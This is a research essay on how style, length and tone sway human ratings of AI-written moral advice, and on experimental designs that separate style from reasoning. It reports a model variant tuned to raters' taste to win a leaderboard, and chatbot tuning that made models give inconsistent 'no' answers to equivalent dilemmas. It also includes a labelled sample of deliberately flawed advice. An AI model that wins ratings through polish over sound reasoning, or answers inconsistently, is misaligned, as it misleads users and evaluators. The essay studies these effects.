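| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 → 9 | 4 → 4 |
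| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

LMSYS wrote in its summary that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but the model's overall rank did not change. ChatGPT-4o was first in both rankings.

A small weight can still change a particular model's rank substantially. Adjusting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to fourteenth, and adjusting for formatting alone moved it to eighth. Its plain layout had apparently lowered its rank more than its shorter answers had.

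These changes match the complaint that prompted the analysis, which is mildly reassuring but does not validate the method, because LMSYS had no independent measure of which model was better. LMSYS also pointed out that the analysis is observational and could go wrong. For example, a model that explains its reasoning step by step will write a longer answer and may also be right more often. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

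### Cheerful answers and blunt ones

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to tone. It used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and also counted emojis. The number of emojis made almost no difference (a weight of −0.004). Positive and very positive tones had small positive weights (0.015 and 0.029), while neutral and negative tones had negative weights (−0.026 and −0.043). Without length and formatting in the regression, the weight for a very positive tone rose to 0.042, which suggests that very positive answers also tend to be longer or more heavily formatted.

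Taken at face value, the weights imply that a very positive answer would beat a neutral one from an equally strong model only about 51% of the time. This estimate is rough because LMArena does not explain how it scaled the tone features, but even an effect four times as large would raise the figure only to 55%. The raw win rates for very positive answers are much higher, at 64% against neutral answers and 78% against negative ones, but they don't account for which models wrote the answers, and stronger models may also write more positive answers.

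Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that users had often asked for harshness in these cases, for instance with "Roast me". The best tone depends on the request, and a single weight for each tone cannot capture this.

LMArena's own examples also show how hard it is to classify tone without classifying content. Its example of a very negative answer responds to a question about when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The answer says, bluntly but correctly, that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. The example of a negative answer chides the user over the wording of a riddle, then gets the riddle wrong, claiming that a girl with one sister has seven. A user who voted against it could have been objecting to the tone or the arithmetic.

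Moral advice would raise this difficulty constantly. A reply that tells someone they have treated a friend badly is likely to sound more negative than one that takes their side. Cheng's participants preferred replies that took their side, so adjusting for tone would raise the critical adviser's score. That adjustment would be right if people were marking down honest criticism, but wrong if they were rightly rejecting unfair criticism.

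### Llama 4 Maverick

When the analysts adjusted for both style and tone, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick were among the models that fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. The experimental Maverick had already caused a dispute. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for public download in April 2025, but LMArena's users had been voting on a different model, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and tightened its policies.

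Later rankings give a rough idea of how far apart the two versions of Maverick were. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* includes a ranking without style control, based on votes released in July 2025, in which the experimental version was ninth, just ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the November 2026 leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 161st and the released Maverick was 260th. The comparison is loose because the two rankings differ in date and probably in their treatment of style.

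The episode shows that a developer can tune a model to raters' taste, and that a high score is then weak evidence about the model the public receives. It does not isolate the effect of style, because the two versions may also have differed in how often they were right. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, a developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the model it is testing is identical to the one it will release. Developers may still test several variants anonymously and pick among them. Arena marks the chosen model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This corrects for a variant that won by luck, but not for one that won because it suits voters' taste, which will legitimately keep its high score.

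A company could do the same with moral advice by testing several versions of a chatbot on people with dilemmas and releasing the one they rated wisest. The chatbot's advice would then appear to have improved in blind ratings, whether the change was in its reasons or its manner.

### Planted errors

Arena's votes can show which features accompany winning answers, but experimenters can test what voters overlook by controlling the answers. Before LMSYS introduced style control, Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, generated answers with deliberate flaws and had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

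"Style Over Substance" (Wu and Aji, 2023) proposed rating each quality separately, with its own Elo scores, instead of giving one overall verdict. This improved language models' judgments, especially on accuracy, but did not significantly improve those of crowd workers. Lay raters of moral advice might likewise give well-written advice a high score for reasoning even when they score the writing separately.

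A grammatical mistake usually leaves the content intact, but an answer that is too short may be missing something the reader needs, so marking it down is partly a judgment of substance. The ranking also doesn't show whether raters noticed the errors, and someone who doesn't know a fact is wrong cannot penalise it. In moral advice, the nearest equivalent of a factual error may be a consideration the adviser overlooked, which is at least as hard for a reader to notice.

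### The leaderboard in late 2026

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, according to the announcement of Arena's dataset of past leaderboards. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another human-preference leaderboard that also has a style control.

Style control appears to be the default for ordinary chat. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the operators noticed that response style had different effects on answers that draw on a web search, and that they would make the ordinary Bradley-Terry model the default for search while they studied the matter. They would not have needed to do this if the ordinary model had already been the default everywhere. If the effect of style differs between chat and search on the same site, a style weight estimated from general chat may well be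 wrong for moral advice, such as a dilemma about a dying parent.

In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to correct for two other biases. It had begun to turn some ordinary one-to-one chats into battles partway through, and in these battles users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias. The term for position is much easier to defend than the one for length, because a longer answer may really be better. Arena picks the two models at random, so the left-hand answer should be no better on average than the right-hand one, and correcting for position does not penalise better answers.

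The term for shared company falls between style and substance. Users may favour a familiar manner, or the second model's reply may follow more naturally from the first one's. After half an hour discussing a personal problem with one adviser, people may also prefer the next reply to sound the same, whatever it recommends.

According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena has ranked models by the factual accuracy of their answers as well as by preference since July 2026. In the same month it introduced automatic evaluations, which use reward models based on millions of users' preferences. If those preferences favour long answers, the automatic evaluations will probably favour them too.

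### Applying the weights to moral advice

Arena has separate leaderboards for eight occupational fields, including software, law, medicine and writing, but none of the eight is for ethics or personal advice. Its style weights are therefore averages over mostly other kinds of tasks. To roughly check their relevance, we can apply the length weight to two experiments on advice and see whether the results are plausible.

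In the experiment by Aharoni's group, GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, which gives a z of 0.11. In Howe's first survey, ChatGPT's answers averaged 280.9 words and the columnists' 142.2, which gives a z of 0.33. To convert these values into votes, we need the standard deviation of z among Arena's battles, which LMSYS's post does not give. If it were 0.3, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would be nearly twice as long.

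For Aharoni's passages, length would then add 0.11 / 0.3 × 0.249, or about 0.09, to GPT-4's log-odds. If the passages were otherwise equal, raters would choose GPT-4's 52% of the time. The median rater's overall score was equivalent to choosing GPT-4 in about 57% of pairs, so length would explain roughly a third of its lead over an even split.

Length would add about 0.27 to the log-odds of preferring ChatGPT's answer in Howe's first survey. In the second survey, where the average lengths were equal, 73% of participants called ChatGPT's answer better. Adding 0.27 raises that to 78%, and the actual figure in the first survey was at least 77%. Guesses of 0.2 or 0.4 for the standard deviation give 80% and 77%, so the result does not depend much on the guess. The two surveys are only loosely comparable, so the agreement could be luck. Still, Arena's votes and Howe's surveys both suggest that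 length has a moderate effect, much too small to account for a three-to-one preference for ChatGPT.

Howe's data could also be used to estimate the preference for ChatGPT at equal lengths directly. A regression with a constant for ChatGPT and a term for the difference in length would adjust for length letter by letter instead of on average. But with 402 votes, a length effect as large as Arena's would be only about two standard errors from zero, and less after allowing for several people judging the same letter. A useful analysis would need thousands of votes on hundreds of dilemmas.

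### Why the adjustment may mislead

Even with that much data, regression removes only the effects of measured features. Arena's terms cover length, formatting and, in the 2025 analysis, tone and emojis. They do not cover fluency, vocabulary, the order of the points or expressed confidence, which led crowd workers to miss errors in the experiment by Hosking's team. Arena does adjust for headers and bold text, but these rarely appear in a newspaper column. If a model wins because its answers sound confident, its adjusted score still includes that advantage, and a reader who treats the score as a measure of substance will be misled. Adding more terms helps, but developers can then move to features that the regression still omits.

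The adjustment can also remove too much. In the case of the false expense claims, one adviser might add a warning that somebody innocent may get the blame, and another might add an equally long sentence of padding. If voters reward only the warning, the length weight will blend a large effect for useful additions with no effect for padding. The regression then deducts the same amount from both advisers, which takes away part of the credit the first earned for its warning and penalizes the second for padding that won it no votes. If padding does impress voters, the deduction is partly right for both, but the votes alone aren't enough to determine how much of the weight comes from each kind of sentence.

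Arena's voters also ask their own questions, unlike raters who judge advice meant for strangers. If Petty and Cacioppo's theory holds here, Arena's length weight might understate the effect on those raters. But many questions on the site may be tests rather than questions the voters need answered. Of the five conversations that LMArena printed to illustrate tone, three were puzzles or trick questions. A person who asks about Sally's sisters already knows the answer and can vote on whether the model got it right, while someone who asks whether to report a friend can't check the answer that way and so may depend more on how it sounds.

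## Designs that separate style from substance

Arena adjusts for style after people vote. Most of the experiments on moral advice instead controlled for it by changing the texts before anyone rated them. The table compares the four controls that researchers have tried.

| Control | What it holds fixed | What it leaves free | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length cap | Maximum or average number of words | Vocabulary, tone, confidence, reasons per sentence | Averages can match while individual pairs do not, and a tight cap may force a writer to drop reasons |
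| Imitating one author | Layout, first-person voice, rough length | Sentence rhythm, smoothness, firmness of the verdict | The sample text teaches the model how the author reasons as well as how he writes |
| Rewriting AI text to look human | Average length and number of typos | Use of "I", choice of arguments | Short, simple text may lose reasons, and raters also become less suspicious of it |
| Regression | The features that someone counted, after the vote | Every feature that nobody counted | It treats a useful addition and equally long padding alike |

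A length cap is an easy and effective way to test one thing, whether a preference survives when both sides write about the same amount. The preference for GPT-4 survived when Howe's team held it to the columnists' word counts. But a cap also changes what a writer can include. A model that has to halve its usual answer will probably drop some reasons, whereas a columnist who always writes to that length chose the reasons to fit.

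Imitation covers many features at once, but nobody specifies which ones, so it is hard to tell afterwards which the model copied. Meincke and colleagues could have checked by comparing sentence length and vocabulary in GPT-4's and Appiah's answers, or by asking regular readers of the column to pick out Appiah's.

When a rewrite matches some features of the human text, raters may give the other features more weight. After Garcia and colleagues matched the AI's answers to human ones in length and typos, raters' guesses about the source depended on words such as "save" and "sacrificing", which are part of the argument. Use of the first person, which the researchers had not matched, also predicted agreement with the rewritten texts but not with the original ones. This first-person result was one significant result in nine tests and may be chance.

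Regression is the only one of the four designs that estimates the size of style's effect, and it works on unaltered texts. However, it needs thousands of votes spread over hundreds of dilemmas. In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues collected 2,115 choices between GPT-4's answers and Appiah's, but on only twenty dilemmas.

All four controls work by removing some style and attributing the remaining preference to the advice. None of the studies that used them deliberately varied the quality of the reasoning, so they cannot show how much the same raters would reward better reasons.

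### One style for both sources

Kilov and colleagues, whose raters compared answers by models and people, suggest having models rephrase the human answers, or people rephrase the models' answers, so that all the texts share a style. Rewriting both would be safer. If only the human answers are rewritten, any gain in their ratings could come from the redrafting itself. And if a model rewrites everything in its usual style, the AI's answers will change far less than the human ones. Rewriting both in a third style, such as that of a plain newspaper report, treats the two sources more equally.

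The rewriting is useful only if it keeps the reasons the same. To check, one reader lists the verdict and reasons in the original, and another, who has not seen the original, lists those in the rewritten version. If the lists differ, the researcher redoes the rewrite or drops the text. The comparison should look for added reasons as well as missing ones, because a skilful editor may repair a bad argument without meaning to.

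Telling an editor what to preserve does not remove the need to check the edited text. In *When AI Gives Advice*, the researchers told a model to keep each Reddit comment's voice and core message and to make short insertions or deletions instead of rewriting it, but the comments nearly tripled in average length. The researchers wanted to know whether the models' advantage was mainly one of style, but they varied who wrote the draft and how the model edited it, and neither variable isolates style or substance. Different people had also rated the unedited versions, in an earlier study where those versions faced weaker competition.

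Suppose that raters prefer AI advice to human advice by 0.6 points on the original texts and by 0.2 on the rewritten ones, and that the rewriting kept every reason. Style then accounts for about 0.4 points of the lead. The remaining 0.2 could come from better reasons or from a feature of style that the rewriting missed, such as the order of the points.

### Planting a moral error

An experimenter can also make the advice worse on purpose and see whether raters notice. Suppose an elderly woman goes into hospital and leaves her key with a neighbour. Her son, whom the neighbour has met twice, asks him to open the flat so that he can look for some papers. A sound answer might read:

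> Telephone your neighbour first. The flat is hers, and she gave you the key to look after it, not to admit visitors. If she agrees, let her son in. If you cannot reach her, he can wait.

Here is an equally smooth answer with a planted error:

> You should let him in. As her son, he has a similar claim to the flat, and by giving you the key she left the decision to you. If she objects, she can tell you when she gets back.

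The second answer confuses looking after a key with having the right to decide who enters. It also gives the son a claim to a home that isn't his, and treats a complaint afterwards as a substitute for asking first.

Wu and Aji could check their planted errors against the facts, but moral errors need a different check. The experimenter could show a plain version to several philosophers who hold different theories, give them plenty of time, and keep only the errors they all identify independently. This restricts the method to clear mistakes, and much bad advice fails less visibly, for instance by never mentioning the person the decision will hurt most.

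Raters should score the whole answer and also mark any sentence they reject. If they mark an error in the plain version of an answer but miss it in the polished version, the style is hiding the error. If they mark it in both and still give the polished version a high score, they have noticed the error but care more about the writing. The score alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

### Reducing an answer to a verdict and its reasons

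Another option is to remove the prose altogether. The second answer about the key would become:

- Verdict: let the son in without asking his mother.
- Reasons: he is her son; whoever holds the key decides; she can object later.

In this form the error is much easier to see. Experts can then compare lists from different sources without knowing how well anyone wrote.

Verdicts are easy to extract reliably. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), models stated their decisions on moral dilemmas in their own words, and two other models from different families classified each decision. The classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. They disagreed only about whether an answer had committed to a verdict at all, so evasive answers are the hardest to classify.

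Reasons are harder to compare. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) scored people's predictions of an answer to a moral question on a scale from 0 to 5. A prediction on the same side as the reference answer earned 5 if it gave essentially the same grounds, 4 if the grounds were closely related and 3 if they were different or missing. The rules forbade rewarding or penalizing fluency, and participants' answers could be at most five words longer than the reference. When three raters tested the rules on 60 sample predictions, they gave identical scores to only 58%, although their scores never differed by more than one point.

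Lists introduce their own biases. They make the number of arguments more obvious, which may sway raters who have little at stake. Whoever writes the list may also tidy up a muddled argument. A list of reasons alone loses the weight the adviser gave each one, so the list should also record which reason mattered most and what would change the verdict.

### A factorial example

A factorial design varies two or more features independently, so that the experimenter can estimate the effect of each. For style and substance, the smallest version needs four texts. The two answers above are the polished ones. The sound answer in a plain style might read:

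> Ring her first. It's her flat and she gave you the key to look after it, not to let people in. If she says yes, let him in. If you can't get hold of her he can wait.

And the weak answer in a plain style:

> Let him in. He's her son so it's pretty much his place too, and she gave you the key so it's up to you who goes in. If she minds she can tell you when she gets back.

All four have 38 words, so length can't explain any difference in their ratings. They match closely but not perfectly in substance, because "pretty much his place too" is slightly stronger than "a similar claim".

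Suppose that an experiment with many such sets of four produced these average ratings on a 7-point scale. The numbers are invented.

| | Plain | Polished | Gain from polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.6 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Weak | 3.8 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Gain from sound reasoning | 0.8 | 0.5 | |

Polish raises ratings by 0.8 points for sound advice and 1.1 for weak advice, an average of 0.95. Sound reasoning raises ratings by 0.8 points for plain advice and 0.5 for polished advice, an average of 0.65. Weak polished advice therefore scores 0.3 points higher than sound plain advice (0.95 − 0.65).

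If the model's answers were poorly reasoned but polished, and the human answers were well reasoned but plain, an ordinary blind comparison would show only the 0.3 difference. The researcher would correctly report that people prefer the model's moral advice, but might wrongly conclude that the model reasons better. The raters in this example reward good reasoning, but they reward polish more.

The example also contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the other. Raters score sound advice 0.8 points higher than weak advice when both are plain, but only 0.5 points higher when both are polished. Smooth writing may make the error harder to notice, or some raters may have given the weak polished answer a 7, the top of the scale, and had no room to score the sound one higher. Asking raters to choose between the two polished answers would help to tell these explanations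 apart, because raters who would give both answers a 7 could still pick the better one.

The sizes of the two effects depend on how bad the weak advice is and how thoroughly the answers were polished, so a larger style effect in one experiment doesn't show that style matters more than substance in general. If the weak answer had told the neighbour to sell the son a copy of the key, the gain from sound reasoning would have been much larger. To draw conclusions about real advice, researchers have to make the differences in style and substance in the experiment resemble those between actual human and AI answers.

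A single set of four texts would not be enough, because polish may help advice about a flat and hurt advice about a funeral. If the true effect varies between dilemmas with a standard deviation of τ, and individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of an average effect is roughly

standard error = √(τ² / D + 4σ² / n)

where D is the number of dilemmas and n is the total number of ratings. (This leaves out differences between raters, which largely cancel if everyone rates all four kinds of text.) Take τ = 0.8 and σ = 1.5. With 4 dilemmas and 1,000 ratings, the standard error is 0.41, so a substance effect of 0.65 would not be statistically significant. Ten times as many ratings would reduce the standard error only to 0.40. With 24 dilemmas and the original 1,000 ratings, it would be 0.19, and the effect would be clear.

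The choice of writers can also confound the results. If one person writes all the weak answers, those answers may share a single kind of mistake. If one model does all the polishing, raters may respond to that model's habits or to a suspicion that an AI wrote the text. Each rater should see only one version of each dilemma, since anyone who reads all four will quickly work out what the experiment is about.

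### Evaluations that rely less on impressions

Researchers have other ways to assess moral reasoning, though most still concentrate on verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. All but one scored verdicts, 33 also asked for justifications, and only 10 considered whether a verdict was reasonable rather than whether it matched a reference answer.

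Kilov and colleagues split moral reasoning into five tasks. Each model and human writer identified which features of a scenario mattered, divided 100 points of weight among them, explained why they mattered, reached an overall judgment and named any missing information. Lay raters compared two sets of answers and chose the better one on each task. For the second experiment, the researchers took 30 stories from an unpublished collection, had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language, and had a moral philosopher choose the best 12. Respondents then had to pick out what mattered from among irrelevant details, without cues from words such as "betrayed".

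The published estimates imply that GPT-4o's list of what mattered would beat the untrained writers' list about 58% of the time on familiar scenarios. On new scenarios, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list would beat the untrained writers' list about 41% of the time.

Style could still have influenced the ratings, as the researchers acknowledge, because the raters read prose and knew nothing else about the writers. The researchers also selected the human answers partly for extensive, persuasive justifications, which favours long, well-written answers. But style alone doesn't easily explain why several models fell behind on the new scenarios, since the models presumably wrote in much the same way both times. The raters seem to have noticed missing content, though this is not certain, because the two experiments used different human answers and most of the raters lived in North America in the first and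 in the UK in the second.

Answers by professional philosophers did no better with lay raters than those by untrained people on any of the five tasks. Philosophers may have no advantage on everyday problems, or the raters may have been unable to recognise it. Agreement among the raters was also modest. They sided with the majority 73% of the time, but with about nine raters per comparison, random choices would produce an average majority of about 64%.

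*MoReBench* (2025) replaces the raters' overall impression with a checklist. Fifty-three people trained in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, each with a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A response gets 100 if it meets every positive criterion and none of the negative ones. OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-120b decides whether a response meets each criterion. Compared with an expert's decisions, it scored about 76 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy in its worst category.

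Experts wrote answers of about 500 words at three levels of quality, and the better answers scored higher on the checklist. Because the answers were about equally long, length is unlikely to explain the difference. The checklist criteria also don't favour one side of a dilemma. Two sets of high-quality answers that argued for opposite conclusions averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily explain.

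When models write freely, though, a longer response has more chances to meet a criterion. MoReBench therefore has a length-corrected score, MoReBench-Hard, which multiplies the ordinary score by 1,000 and divides it by the model's average response length in characters. A model that scores 60 with responses of 3,000 characters drops to 20, below a model that scores 30 with 1,000 characters. This correction gives a response twice as long half the credit for meeting the same criteria, a much harsher rule than Arena's. In the five model families with several sizes, the largest model never had the best ordinary score, but it had the best corrected score in four of them.

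Style can also affect scores through the criteria, because about 13% of them concern whether the reasoning is clear and systematic, which a well-organised text satisfies more easily. The main results come from scoring the reasoning that models write before they answer, rather than the advice a user would usually read.

Still, the checklist penalises detached, noncommittal answers, which raters may like. Reasoning by Claude Opus 4.1 met only 32% of the criteria about helping the person to act, compared with 71% for GPT-5 mini. The researchers found that the Claude models often gave a detached analysis and recommended a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps. GPT-4's noncommittal answer about the dolphins would probably lose points on these criteria too, although most of Howe's raters preferred GPT-4's answers. Scores on MoReBench also had no clear relationship with rankings on Chatbot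 Arena, though a comparison of about 14 models is too small to rule out a moderate one.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) put the same choice to a model in logically equivalent wordings and checked whether its choice stayed the same, so they needed no raters to judge the answers. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. One wording asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on the call rather than help. Anyone who answers no to the first question should answer yes to the second, but the models tended to answer no to both.

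According to PsyPost, the team tested four models from 2024 and compared them with 285 people in the first study and 474 in the second. The people's answers were far more stable than the models'. In the final study, the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 tuned to be a chatbot had the bias and the version without that tuning did not, so Maier thinks the tuning introduced it. Maier also argues that developers cannot find such faults by asking people how good the responses are.

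Two people with the roommate problem could word it differently and receive two fluent letters, each advising its recipient against their own proposal. A rater who saw either letter might give it a high score, and rating letters one at a time would not reveal the contradiction. Counting answers also keeps polish from affecting the result.

However, the test measures consistency, and a model could be consistently wrong. *OMIT the Action* (2026) objects that the team used only 13 paired scenarios and few families of models. The question's format may also cause some of the inconsistency. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

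Huang measured how much form matters in ten newer models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias towards "no" of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word itself and −0.21 from a preference for whichever option was printed last. The verdicts that models gave in free text closely matched those from a separate set of numerical ratings (median correlation 0.87). Rewording a question may therefore change a one-word answer more than it changes the full letter of advice that a person with a dilemma would normally receive.

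### Whether style belongs to good advice

A person who asks for advice has to understand it, and may need to hear it kindly. A good adviser puts the most important reason first, uses words the person knows, and can tell when a blunt sentence would end the conversation. A list with a verdict and three reasons may be sound but useless to someone who is grieving. *When AI Gives Advice* had raters score how supportive and respectful each reply was, citing research that a respectful tone makes people more willing to engage. MoReBench's criteria, written by philosophers, include clarity. If expression is part of what makes advice good, a study that removes it is no longer measuring advice.

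This is a good objection to some uses of style control, but it treats two questions as one. The first is which advice is better to receive. To answer it, people should rate the text as written, because style control would distort the results. The best judges are people who have the problem, preferably after they have acted on the advice. The second is which reasoning is sounder, meaning whether the adviser noticed what mattered, got it right and drew a verdict that follows. Rewording does not make reasoning sounder, so advice that gives the neighbour a right to decide who enters the flat is wrong however it is worded.

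The two questions can have different answers for the same text. Someone might reasonably prefer to receive the polished letter that says to let the son in, even though following its advice would let a near-stranger into a sick woman's home. A claim that a model has expert moral judgment depends on the second question, so ratings of whole letters are weak evidence for that claim.

The interaction between style and substance in a factorial experiment bears on this dispute. If clear writing is good because it shows readers the reasoning, polish should widen the gap between the ratings of sound and weak advice. In the invented example, the gap narrows. Long explanations didn't help people judge factual answers in Steyvers's experiment, but none of the experiments on moral advice described above tested whether polish helps people judge that advice.

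Some features of an answer involve both style and substance. For example, saying which reason matters most makes an answer easier to follow, but it is also a claim about the case that could be mistaken, so a rewrite meant to change only style should keep it.

### A short protocol

1. Decide whether the study asks which advice is better to receive or which reasoning is sounder, and preregister the comparison that will answer it.
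2. Collect at least 24 dilemmas, including some long, untidy ones in which the important facts are easy to miss. Get answers from several people and several models, and keep the first answer from each. Choosing the best answers from one side would tilt the comparison.
3. Have readers who don't know the sources list each answer's verdict, its reasons and the weight it gives them. Ask philosophers with different views to score the lists for soundness.
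4. Have several editors, both human and AI, write a plain and a polished version of every answer at about the same length. Ask new readers to list the reasons again, and drop any version that has gained or lost one.
5. Plant a clear moral error in copies of some of the sound answers, in both styles.
6. Ask raters for their own verdict on each dilemma, then show them one version of one answer. Ask them to rate it and mark any sentence they reject. Leave the question about who wrote the answers until the end. Have a separate group rate the original texts.
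7. Put each dilemma to the models again in equivalent wordings, ask for free-text answers, and count how often the verdict changes.
8. In the analysis, treat the dilemmas, writers and raters as samples from larger groups. Report the effect of style, the effect of soundness and their interaction next to the ratings of the original texts.
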